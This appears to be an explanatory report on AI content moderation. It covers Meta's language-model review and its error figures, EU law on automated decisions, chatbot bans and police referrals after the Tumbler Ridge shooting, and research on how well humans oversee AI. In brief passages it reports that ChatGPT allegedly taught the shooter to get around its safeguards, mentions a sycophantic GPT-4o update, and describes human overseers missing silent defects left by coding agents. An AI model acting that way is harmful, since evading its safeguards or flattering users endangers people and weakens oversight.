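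Insiders told the Financial Times that the change would save Meta billions of dollars, and that the company mainly wanted to help pay for its AI investments. Meta denies this and says the aim is better quality.

Heise online also reports that Meta trained the models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals. Appeals include many difficult cases, but mostly ones in which Meta acted and the user objected. They probably include few violations that Meta wrongly left up, so the models need other examples to learn to recognize those. As language models take over more reviews, Meta will also have fewer recent human decisions to train them on when slang or policies change. Meta reportedly used Google's Gemini at first, then told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Error rates measured on one model may not hold for the other.

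In June, some employees said that the rollout was too fast, that the models blocked or hid harmless content, and that Meta lacked adequate measures of performance. Meta rejected the criticism. In November, the employees who complained to the Guardian about errors in languages other than English also said that the systems often removed legitimate posts and that users had more trouble getting mistakes corrected. One employee tried to contact teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed.

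Employees also described "skeleton teams". Harrison Dupré writes that some teams have two-thirds or half of their former staff left, while *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports cuts of half or two-thirds. Meta had cut about 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its workforce, that spring, according to The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026). APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* (2026) notes that the cuts reached the integrity teams, which deal with abuse on the platforms. APC, a network of digital rights groups, fears that the consequences will be worst where online abuse has already led to persecution offline.

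Employees mostly hear about the cases that go wrong, so their reports can't show how common errors are. These reports are better evidence about staffing and how hard it is to get an error fixed. According to *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026), users have similar complaints about mistaken account bans, and an appeal often leads only to more AI.

### What Meta's comparison with humans leaves out

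Meta told the Guardian that in its latest tests, automated moderation made 13% fewer mistakes than humans and found 10% more violations. The Financial Times had reported the same figures in June, so either Meta was repeating old results or new tests had given identical ones.

Suppose human reviewers remove 1,000 posts, 900 of them correctly. If "mistakes" means wrongful removals, the AI systems would correctly remove 990 posts and wrongly remove 87. Precision, the share of removals that are correct, would rise from 90% to about 92%, a useful but modest improvement. These figures would differ if "mistakes" also included violations left up.

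It is also unclear who the humans in the comparison were. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company compares each system's decisions with those of its "most experienced reviewers" before using it. The result is impressive if the comparison used these reviewers, but less so if it used hurried contractors, who would be easier to outperform.

If the experienced reviewers' labels are treated as the correct answers, an AI system can match their score but never beat it. To find out whether the system is more accurate than those reviewers, Meta would need other experts to judge both sets of decisions without knowing which came from the machine.

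An average can also hide large differences between languages. In this invented example, the AI makes 13% fewer mistakes overall but twice as many in less common languages:

| | Decisions | Mistakes by people | Mistakes by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely used languages | 900,000 | 90,000 | 67,000 |
| Other languages | 100,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 87,000 |

Meta's figures and its employees' complaints could therefore both be right. But Meta previously covered only about 80 languages, and for many others, the realistic alternative to an imperfect language model may be very little moderation.

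Simply counting moderation errors gives each one the same weight. Deleting a joke counts as much as deleting evidence of police violence, and missing a spam link counts as much as missing a threat. A system could therefore make fewer errors overall and still make more of the serious ones. Harrison Dupré says Futurism has found Meta leaving up AI-generated videos of child abuse even after users reported them.

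### Meta's published precision

Meta also publishes an error measure, precision, for enforcement by people and machines combined. To estimate it, Meta's staff label samples of the content it has acted on. Two people may review the same item, and a third decides if they disagree, according to Meta's *Precision* (2025). The measure covers most enforcement on Facebook and Instagram.

| Period | Facebook | Instagram |
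|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | More than 90% | More than 87% |
| End of the first half of 2026 | About 91% | About 92% |

The first row comes from Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), which also says that the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted. This rate is far lower than one wrongful removal in ten because it measures the same errors as a share of all posts, and Meta removes less than 1% of posts. Meta counted more than 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram that quarter, according to Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*. Together, they come to more than 570,000 a day.

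In the following quarter, a software bug more than doubled the number of false positives for what Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) calls "a very brief period". If the normal number was similar to the previous quarter's, the bug added over half a million mistakes for each day it lasted.

The rise in precision doesn't prove that language models are better at moderation, because Meta had also narrowed its automated enforcement to allow more speech. Acting only on clearer cases tends to raise precision but leave more violations up. There is some evidence that violations left up did not increase on a large scale. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) finds that *prevalence*, the estimated share of content views that go to violating material, was stable in most categories in the first half of 2026. The prevalence of violent and graphic content rose by about 0.05 percentage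 points on both platforms, which Meta attributes to world events.

Meta credits language models with a fall in the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook, from 0.10–0.11% in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. However, Meta had said in March that it was also starting to use AI to measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this, so part of the fall could come from a change in labelling. Measured nudity on Instagram had earlier risen from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% after Meta changed its reviewers' training and procedures, apparently without any real increase.

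If a platform uses similar models for enforcement and measurement, violating pictures of a kind that the models fail to recognise will stay up and will also go uncounted when they appear in the measurement sample. Pinterest does not use its measurement model for enforcement.

Meta says it removed over 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. That percentage covers only the ads Meta removed. If the same number ran without anyone noticing, Meta would have caught at most half of all scam ads, but the figure would still be 92%.

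### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to disclose more about their automated moderation. When a platform removes a post or reduces its reach for breaking the rules, it generally has to give the user a statement of reasons, including whether it used automation to find the post and to make the decision. Online platforms, except small ones, also send these statements to a public database run by the European Commission. Their transparency reports must include indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated moderation, which the largest platforms must break down by official EU language. Meta says it moved its reports to a twice-yearly schedule in 2026 to match the timing of these requirements.

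A platform's share of automated decisions is a poor guide to how much human judgement it uses. If a classifier finds a post and a person removes it, only the detection is automated. If Meta replaces that person with a language model, the decision is automated too, even if the outcomes stay the same. The removal of the Colombian cartoon was an automated decision, but it repeated a human judgement.

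Error rates are comparable only if platforms measure them the same way. Suppose a platform automatically removes a million posts, 80,000 of them wrongly. If users appeal 5% of the wrongful removals and win three-quarters of those appeals, the platform will reverse 3,000 removals. An error rate based on successful appeals would be 0.3%, while one based on a random sample of removals would be about 8%. Meta's 91% precision is also hard to compare with the 84% that Singh and colleagues found for Bluesky's labels, because their sample did not match Bluesky's usual mix of labels.

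The breakdown by language could help test the employees' complaints for languages such as Greek or Portuguese. But the law doesn't require it for Arabic, Hindi or Bengali, which are not official EU languages.

### The Oversight Board and the EFF

The Oversight Board's leaders welcomed much of Meta's plan. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues wrote that advanced AI could reduce wrongful removals, give users better explanations and improve moderation in languages that platforms have neglected. They added that it could find violations on a scale that people can't and spare reviewers some of the worst material. The EFF also acknowledges the benefit to reviewers.

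Their main condition is that Meta publish the results of its tests and red teaming, including how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones. They also want independent oversight, which the Board offers to provide, and regular audits of the models' real performance. They warn that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and that mistakes could be disastrous during a crisis.

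The EFF has become more resigned to automation. In 2020, as platforms adopted automated moderation during the pandemic, it argued that its use should be temporary, transparent and easy to appeal. In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, York and McSherry (2026) no longer expect it to be temporary. The second part of their series argues that accountability has to keep pace with automation.

The Colombian case supports both the EFF's emphasis on appeals and the Board's emphasis on publishing errors. Appeals restored individual posts and triggered Meta's alert, but Meta left the cartoon in its bank until an outside body asked about it.

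## Account bans, appeals and reports to the police

Users can try again after a company removes a post or blocks an answer. If it closes their account, they lose everything in it, which may include contacts, saved work or an income, until somebody reverses the decision.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) points out that a message can seem harmless on its own but be part of a worrying pattern within a long conversation or across several. For example, a man might ask what time a library closes and, a week later, how to find out which car a librarian drives, two questions that suggest stalking only when read together.

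A longer history also creates more chances for false alarms. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless conversations, and someone has 2,000 conversations in a year. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false flag would be about 63%, and the chance of five or more would be only about 0.4%. But the errors probably aren't independent. A crime novelist who triggers one false flag is likely to trigger others for the same reason, and each one makes her look more suspicious. This is a good reason to hear her explanation before making a ban permanent.

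### From a flag to a ban

OpenAI's process has roughly these steps:

1. Classifiers, reasoning models, hash matching and other tools flag an account or a conversation.
2. A trained reviewer reads the flagged material along with the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern of behaviour.
3. The reviewer dismisses the case, finds a violation or passes it on for closer review.
4. If the violation justifies a ban, OpenAI disables the account. It may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop the user from opening new ones.
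5. The user can appeal, and OpenAI reviews the decision.
6. Separately, investigators use structured criteria to assess the few cases that suggest serious harm in the real world. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others.

Meta usually reaches a ban more gradually. It normally warns a user after the first strike, or recorded violation, imposes restrictions after further strikes, and closes the account after enough of them. Most strikes expire after a year. But Meta can close an account after a single violation if it is serious enough, such as posting child sexual exploitation material or a credible threat to kill someone.

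Companies report child abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States, which reviews the reports and forwards them to the police, according to OpenAI. OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*. Anthropic made 15,079, of which 12,614 came from hash matching, which finds images that somebody has already identified as abuse. Reporting a possible attack, by contrast, requires predicting what a person will do.

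### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia. She killed her mother and 11-year-old brother at the family home, and five students and a teacher at the local secondary school, according to CBS News' *How ChatGPT helped fuel the Tumbler Ridge shooter's violent fantasies*. She injured about 25 others before killing herself, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

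OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT in June 2025. According to a letter from the company's vice president of global policy to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026), an automated system detected the account, and people then reviewed it to decide whether she had broken the usage policy and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account but did not contact the police, because it had not found "credible and imminent planning". She then used a second account, and OpenAI's system for detecting banned users who return did not detect it. The company discovered that account only after her name became public, and then reported it to the police.

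The automated flag and the ban both worked as intended but did not protect anyone. A ban keeps a person off one product without making them less dangerous, and the company can no longer see what they are planning unless it recognises a new account as theirs.

OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for contacting the police. A case can now qualify even if the user has not discussed a target, a method and a time, and experts in mental health and behaviour help assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025. She wrote that work on the criteria had begun "several months ago", which suggests it started before the shooting. If the new criteria were already in use before the shooting, applying them to old bans might have identified this account in time, but O'Leary mentions no such review.

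OpenAI also promised to set up direct contacts with the Canadian police, improve its detection of returning users, and periodically reassess the thresholds that its automated systems use for violence.

British Columbia gives a different account of the decision in a lawsuit filed in California in September 2026. The province alleges that OpenAI's reviewers recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that the company's leaders refused (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026). "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy," the province argues. Teachers, students and a principal who survived the attack have also sued, alleging a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities (The Straits Times, *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026).

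No court had ruled on these allegations when the province sued. In a brief response, OpenAI expressed sympathy and said it was committed to working with the police, but did not address the claim about its leaders. The company had already asked the court to dismiss dozens of related claims, arguing that the case belongs in British Columbia.

If the reviewers followed a rule that was too strict, loosening it should help. But if leaders overruled the reviewers, a looser rule might make little difference unless reviewers can also refer cases themselves.

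The chats would help settle this, but OpenAI refused to give them to the province. CBS News reports that an amended lawsuit alleges the shooter had played out the attack dozens of times with ChatGPT. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) cites an American journalist's report that the chatbot taught the shooter how to get around its safeguards. Only chats from before the ban can show whether the June 2025 decision was reasonable. Anything she wrote on the second account is evidence of what OpenAI missed later.

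### An alleged reversal by a human reviewer

In the Tumbler Ridge case, people confirmed the automated finding that the account broke the rules. A woman who is suing OpenAI anonymously alleges that in her case, a person wrongly overruled the automated finding. She says her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to produce false clinical reports that portrayed her as abusive and dangerous, then sent them to her family, friends and colleagues.

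According to her complaint, an automated system flagged the man's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" in August 2025 and deactivated it. The next day, a member of OpenAI's safety team allegedly decided that the suspension was a mistake, although the chat logs included the names of people he was targeting. She also says OpenAI took no action when she reported the abuse. Police arrested him in January 2026 on four felony charges involving bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon, but he was found incompetent to stand trial.

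OpenAI said it suspended the account on 8 April, when it first learned of the situation. Five days later, a California judge ordered the company to give the woman's lawyers the chat logs and keep the account blocked until a hearing on 6 May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order was temporary and did not establish what happened in August.

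If the allegation is true, the flag's name may have contributed to the mistake. A reviewer who checked only whether the man was planning to use a weapon of mass destruction could reasonably have concluded that he wasn't, and missed a threat to one woman.

### Bans that may be wrong

The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) is the Board's first decision on a permanent account ban. It concerns an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers who twice posted a journalist's face with a bullseye over it. The Board agreed with the ban but criticised the process, which it said had failed both the journalist and the user. Meta did not review either threat promptly and found them only after the journalist complained to employees she knew, an option most people don't have.

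Meta had restricted the user's account ten times, but only by preventing him from broadcasting live. It doesn't temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for violations, so it had no step between that restriction and a permanent ban. The Board suggested making an account read-only for a set period. It also found that Meta's published rules contradicted each other: one page listed a 30-day restriction after five strikes, and another listed it after ten.

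Before publishing its decision, the Board received more than 750 eligible public comments, mostly from people who said Meta had closed their accounts wrongly or without a clear reason. Many said Meta had falsely accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material. Others said hackers had used their accounts, or that they had been unable to appeal. The Board did not verify these claims, and people with a grievance are the most likely to comment, so the comments can't show how common wrongful bans are.

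Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans and how many appeals succeed. The table combines Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), updated in July, with the page's January edition. The percentages are calculated from Anthropic's rounded figures.

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
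| Successful appeals | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals as a share of bans | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Successful appeals as a share of bans | 0.12% | 0.37% |

The share of appeals that succeeded roughly tripled. Anthropic's bans may have become less accurate, or its reviewers may have become more willing to reverse them. As with removed posts, successful appeals reveal only some of the mistakes. If 1% of the banned users who didn't appeal were innocent, that would add about 110,000 wrongful bans in six months. Anthropic also bans users for reasons other than dangerous behaviour, such as opening an account from an unsupported location, according to its *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, and the published totals don't separate the reasons.

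OpenAI's transparency page gives no overall totals for bans, appeals or referrals to the police.

People in the EU can also take a dispute with a social media platform to an outside body. One of these, Appeals Centre Europe, received more than 14,000 requests about suspended accounts between June 2025 and March 2026. More than 5,000 were within its scope, but platforms supplied the content it needed in fewer than 150 cases, according to the centre's *Transparency Report* (2026). It disagreed with the platform in 35% of those. This is a poor estimate of the error rate, because the sample is small and includes only cases where platforms supplied the content. When a platform sends nothing, the centre rules for the user by default, but its decisions aren't binding, so the platform can keep the account suspended.

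### The legal right to human review

Two European laws limit how far companies can automate these decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers the original decision, and Article 20 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) covers complaints about it.

| | DSA, Article 20 | GDPR, Article 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Online platforms, which make users' content public, except small ones | Organisations that process personal data under EU law |
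| What it covers | Complaints about removed or restricted content, suspended or closed accounts, and reported content left up | Decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly significant effects |
| What it requires | Free complaints for at least six months, decided under the supervision of qualified staff and not solely by automated means | No such decisions, unless a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents |
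| The person's rights | A reasoned decision and information about outside bodies that can settle the dispute | Under the contract and consent exceptions, a human review and a chance to respond and contest the decision |

Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) allows a platform to ban someone automatically, provided that software alone doesn't decide the person's complaint about the ban. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that users contested 165 million decisions through platforms' own systems in the DSA's first two years and won about 30% of the time. These figures include removed posts and reduced visibility as well as bans.

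Article 22 of the GDPR may apply to an automated ban if losing the account seriously affects the person. A trader who sells everything through Instagram has a stronger case than someone banned from a free chatbot who can easily switch to another. A company can't avoid the rule by having an employee approve every ban without reviewing it, because European regulators' guidance requires meaningful human involvement.

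It is less clear how Article 20 applies to chatbots, since a private conversation isn't published. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* says users can challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says only some aspects of Claude.ai fall within the Act. In August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) says the designation brings duties such as risk assessments and independent audits for ChatGPT's search function. But Article 20 applies to online platforms, so the designation alone doesn't give a banned ChatGPT user a right to human review.

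Users may be unable to tell whether a person reviewed their appeal. In *Reports of Widespread False-Positive Account Suspensions*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a subscriber alleges that every appeal brought only an automated reply. But a person could have made the decision even if software sent the reply. The Oversight Board wants companies to tell users what part automation played.

### Privacy and public safety

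The case for telling the police more often is that a company may be the only one to see a warning, and the police can check things the company can't, such as whether the user has a gun or a history of violence. British Columbia's argument about a single telephone call is persuasive because a call is a small burden compared with the loss of eight lives.

But companies have to decide whom to report without knowing which users will attack. Suppose OpenAI bans 10,000 people a year for violent content, and ten of them would go on to attack someone. Under a strict rule, it might refer 50 people to the police, including four of the ten. Under a looser rule, it might refer 1,000, including eight. It would then report four more attackers, but also 946 more people who would not have attacked anyone, or about 237 for each extra attacker. These figures are invented, but planned attacks are rare enough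 that under any broad rule, companies will report many harmless people.

What happens to those people depends on the police. A short conversation with an officer may do little harm, but sending armed officers to the home of someone in a mental health crisis can be dangerous. Fear of being reported may also stop people from telling a chatbot about violent thoughts, including people it could have encouraged to get help. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI has to protect the privacy of the "vast majority" who use its products responsibly.

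A referral to the police also bypasses a legal safeguard. When a government asks for a user's data, OpenAI requires valid legal process unless it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI reports that it received ten emergency requests in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to one. When the company initiates contact with the police, its staff decide whether the danger justifies disclosure.

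The looser criteria seem justified for cases like Tumbler Ridge, where reviewers had already found the conduct serious enough for a ban. Requiring a target, a method and a time would miss attackers who don't describe their plans in full. But the downside of the change depends on how many people OpenAI now reports and how often the police find a real threat. O'Leary promised to work on transparency about these referrals. If OpenAI published both numbers, outsiders could judge whether the criteria are now too loose.

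## How well people check machine decisions

Experiments show that human review makes automated decisions safer only under certain conditions, though laws and company policies often treat it as a safeguard.

### When the pair beats both

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The researchers measured differences with Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

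Which party was stronger made a large difference. When people were better than the AI, the pair beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). One team in the analysis used the same design for several tasks, including these two:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
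| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine.

Most of those experiments used AI that predates today's chatbots. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) therefore repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. The October 2026 results cover 420 papers and are similar to the earlier ones. Human-AI pairs did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35), although few of the experiments tested the AI alone. Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the work, but this is only a correlation across studies. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the process.

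In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested a way to divide fact-checking between people and AI at Google DeepMind. An AI system and paid online raters judged whether 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. The researchers kept the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and used the human majority's verdict for the other 280 sentences.

| Who decided | Accuracy |
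|---|---|
| One person, on average | 75.1% |
| Majority of several people | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with people deciding the 280 uncertain cases | 89.3% |
| The same, but people also saw evidence the AI had found | 91.3% |

People were worse than the AI overall, but on the 280 uncertain sentences they were right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI. The method works only if the AI's confidence scores are informative and people don't find the same cases equally hard. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using these same sentences, so the gain might be slightly smaller on new ones.

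### Deferring to the machine

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured its effect on labelling with 410 crowdworkers. In the main experiment, five people labelled each of 200 excerpts from conversations about COVID-19 in New York, using themes such as mistrust of vaccines. A label counted if at least three of the five chose it.

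In the group that did not see GPT-4's suggestions, the majority chose only 40% of the labels it had suggested. In groups that saw them, the majority chose 81–87%, whether or not people were told that the suggestions came from AI. The suggestions made people more confident but no faster, though answering an extra question about the suggestions may have taken some of their time.

These themes are subjective, so GPT-4's labels weren't necessarily wrong. But GPT-4's F1 score was 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones. A company that builds its reference set by asking staff to approve a model's labels could therefore greatly overestimate the model's accuracy.

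Automation bias may be weaker among professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. Three of the nine had similar conditions, and their evidence of the bias was much weaker. Crowdworkers have little reason to question a plausible suggestion. Professional moderators know their policy better, but they often work under time pressure.

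Reviewers' accuracy also depends on what they are shown. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, people who saw the AI's verdict and reasoning were less accurate than unassisted raters when the AI was wrong. People who saw only search results and quotations were not, and when the AI was right, this evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. But after the raters had gained more practice, the evidence no longer helped, and showing them everything, including the verdict and confidence score, made them less accurate. A company may therefore need to retest its review screen as its staff gain experience.

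Supervising an AI agent is harder still, because the person has to check a long series of actions. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw coding agents. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, while their success at finding defects varied widely. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes a display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but they weren't meaningfully more accurate.

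### Missing rare violations

People miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Participants searched for targets such as weapons in baggage scans or a letter T among Ls. In earlier experiments of this kind, making targets rarer raised the share people missed from 10% to 30–40%.

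People don't seem to lose the ability to tell a target from a harmless item. Instead, they demand more evidence before reporting one. Psychologists measure the ability by d′:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into standard deviations of a normal distribution. Someone who finds 90% of targets and raises false alarms on 10% of harmless items has a d′ of 2.56. Becoming more cautious about flagging items is like raising a classifier's threshold. If the same person then finds 65% of targets and raises false alarms on 1.5% of harmless items, their d′ is still 2.56.

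Across the studies, this shift towards caution was large (g = −1.80), while d′ did not change significantly. The average probably overstates the shift, because smaller studies tended to report larger ones. Professional radiologists and airport screeners were not reliably less affected than novices. Feedback after every item made the shift larger, perhaps because people kept hearing that they were right to report nothing.

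Lapses of attention also contribute. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 participants and compared searches in which targets appeared 10% or 50% of the time. They concluded that mind wandering was the main reason people missed rare targets.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from tasks in which people search images. Deciding whether a message is a threat is more like sorting items into categories, and Caruso and colleagues note that rarity can have the opposite effect on sorting. Without feedback, people may widen a category as clear examples become scarce. A moderator who rarely sees a real threat might start to count rude jokes as threats.

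### Harm to reviewers

In a survey reported in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, 28.7% of moderators said they saw distressing content every day. Over three-quarters had encountered hate speech, and about a third had encountered child sexual abuse material. Moderators who saw distressing content daily scored about 4.5 points higher on a scale of psychological distress than those who saw it weekly or monthly. They also scored 8.7 points higher on a scale of secondary trauma, which comes from witnessing other people's suffering.

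People with weekly or monthly exposure scored almost the same as those with less, so rotating staff to avoid daily exposure might help. But it's impossible to tell from the survey whether exposure caused the distress. The questions were about content that moderators themselves found distressing, and someone who is already struggling may find more of it distressing.

Red-teamers face a similar risk. *When Testing AI Tests Us* points out that they must repeatedly provoke disturbing material from a model and record it. *HateBuffer* (2025) explores modifying the text of hate speech before moderators read it. This could remove details that reviewers need, so a company would have to check the effect on accuracy.

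### How many reviewers a queue needs

The number of reviewers on duty each day depends on the number of flags and how fast people can read them:

reviewers = flags per day × readings per flag / (items per hour × hours per day)

Suppose a chatbot handles a million conversations a day, of which 1,000 violate the policy, and a person reviews every flagged conversation. Each reviewer reads 20 an hour for five hours, or 100 a day. The table uses the same three thresholds as the earlier chatbot example and assumes that reviewers miss 30% of the violations in the longest queue, 20% in the middle one and 10% in the shortest, because reviewers miss more when violations are rarer.

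| Threshold | Flags per day | Share that are violations | Reviewers on duty | Missed by the classifier | Missed by reviewers | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 20,970 | 5% | 210 | 10 | 297 | 307 |
| 0.90 | 5,945 | 16% | 60 | 50 | 190 | 240 |
| 0.98 | 1,799 | 44% | 18 | 200 | 80 | 280 |

Raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.98 cuts the workload by 70% and misses 40 more violations. Lowering it to 0.60 takes three and a half times as many reviewers and still misses more violations, because the extra violations the reviewers overlook outnumber the extra ones the classifier flags. These results depend heavily on the miss rates, which are invented. If reviewers missed 10% in every queue, the lowest threshold would miss 109 violations, the fewest of the three. A company should therefore measure its reviewers' miss rate before choosing a threshold.

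Keeping 60 reviewers on duty every day requires at least 84 employees if each works five days a week, and reading every flag twice would double that. If the company lowered the threshold to 0.60 without hiring anyone, reviewers would have about 51 seconds for each conversation instead of three minutes.

Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, made a similar calculation for Twitter, using posts from one day in September 2022. No model they tested identified hate speech reliably enough to be used without human review, but the best ones gave about half of hateful tweets scores in the top 3.2%. If each moderator reviewed 100 of the highest-scoring tweets an hour, preventing 80% of engagement with hate speech in eight languages would take about 7,200 moderators, or about 21,700 with three independent readings per tweet. For English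 alone, three readings per tweet would cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue.

This simulation assumes that moderators correctly handle every hateful tweet they read, which seems optimistic given the research on rare targets. But Tonneau and colleagues think three readings per tweet is more than platforms usually provide.

### Designing the review

A company can reduce automation bias by asking reviewers for their verdict before showing them the machine's. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance. However, if the queue contains only flagged items, reviewers already know what the machine decided, so the company would have to mix in unflagged items to hide its verdict.

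If those unflagged items are a random sample large enough to include rare harms, they also show what the classifier misses. Tonneau and colleagues had people label random samples of tweets and found that 80% of the hateful ones were still online five months later.

Random samples also make violations rarer in the queue, which could make reviewers more likely to miss them. Inserting known violations may offset this. Airports similarly project fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real bags. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* with 102 students looking for a T among Ls. Each student saw 250 real displays, 10% of which contained a T, with and without 50 extra displays that gave feedback. For about half the students, the extra displays all contained a T and were scattered among the real ones. The other students saw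 the extra displays in a single block, and half of those displays contained a T. Both methods helped students find more of the real targets, with almost no increase in false alarms.

But in a second experiment, the benefit depended on how often the known targets matched the real ones. Planting explicit death threats in a queue might therefore do little to help reviewers notice veiled ones. In an earlier study of seven remedies, *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms.

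Known cases can also measure how well reviewers perform. If a reviewer finds 42 of 50 planted violations, their estimated recall is 84%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 71% to 92%. Tonneau and colleagues put four known violations in every batch of 2,500 tweets and sent the whole batch back if the annotator missed any.

Adding a second independent reviewer can reduce misses or increase them, depending on the rule for combining their verdicts. If each reviewer misses 30% of violations and their errors are independent, together they miss 9% when one flag is enough and 51% when both must agree. Requiring agreement also reduces false accusations. In practice, reviewers' errors often overlap, as they did with Meta's Colombian cartoon. Becker and colleagues report mixed evidence on whether a second reader reduces the prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that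 inserting known cases was no better than using two readers in simulated breast screening.

Finally, reviewers need the authority to act on what they find. OpenAI launched its sycophantic GPT-4o update even though some testers were uneasy about it, and British Columbia alleges that the company's leaders overruled reviewers before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. A company could let designated reviewers delay a launch or refer a case without approval, and require anyone who overrules them to record the reason.

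### Which decisions to give to people

Since people can't check everything well, companies have to choose where to use them. Four conditions favour a human decision:

- **The rule is unclear or contested.** A machine can apply one reading of the rule consistently, but somebody has to choose the reading. In Tonneau and colleagues' study, even trained native speakers agreed only moderately on what was hateful, with a kappa of 0.50.
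- **The harm is new.** A classifier may have no examples of it, and the policy may not mention it. Once people have written a rule and labelled some cases, machines can take over much of the work.
- **The consequence is severe or hard to reverse.** This covers permanent bans and reports to the police. It also applies to AI agents, whose errors can be costly or irreversible. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to supervise agents while they work, because checking the finished output doesn't reliably catch their errors.
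- **Someone must answer for the choice.** The person needs enough time and information to make the decision. A moderator who reads 100 items an hour has 36 seconds for each and can hardly answer for them all.

The case against relying on people is strong. On Bluesky, people typically take days to label a threat, while software often labels pornography within seconds. Cisco's human annotators disagreed with one another more often than language models did when given the same rules. In Jain and colleagues' study, the AI was more accurate than a majority of several people.

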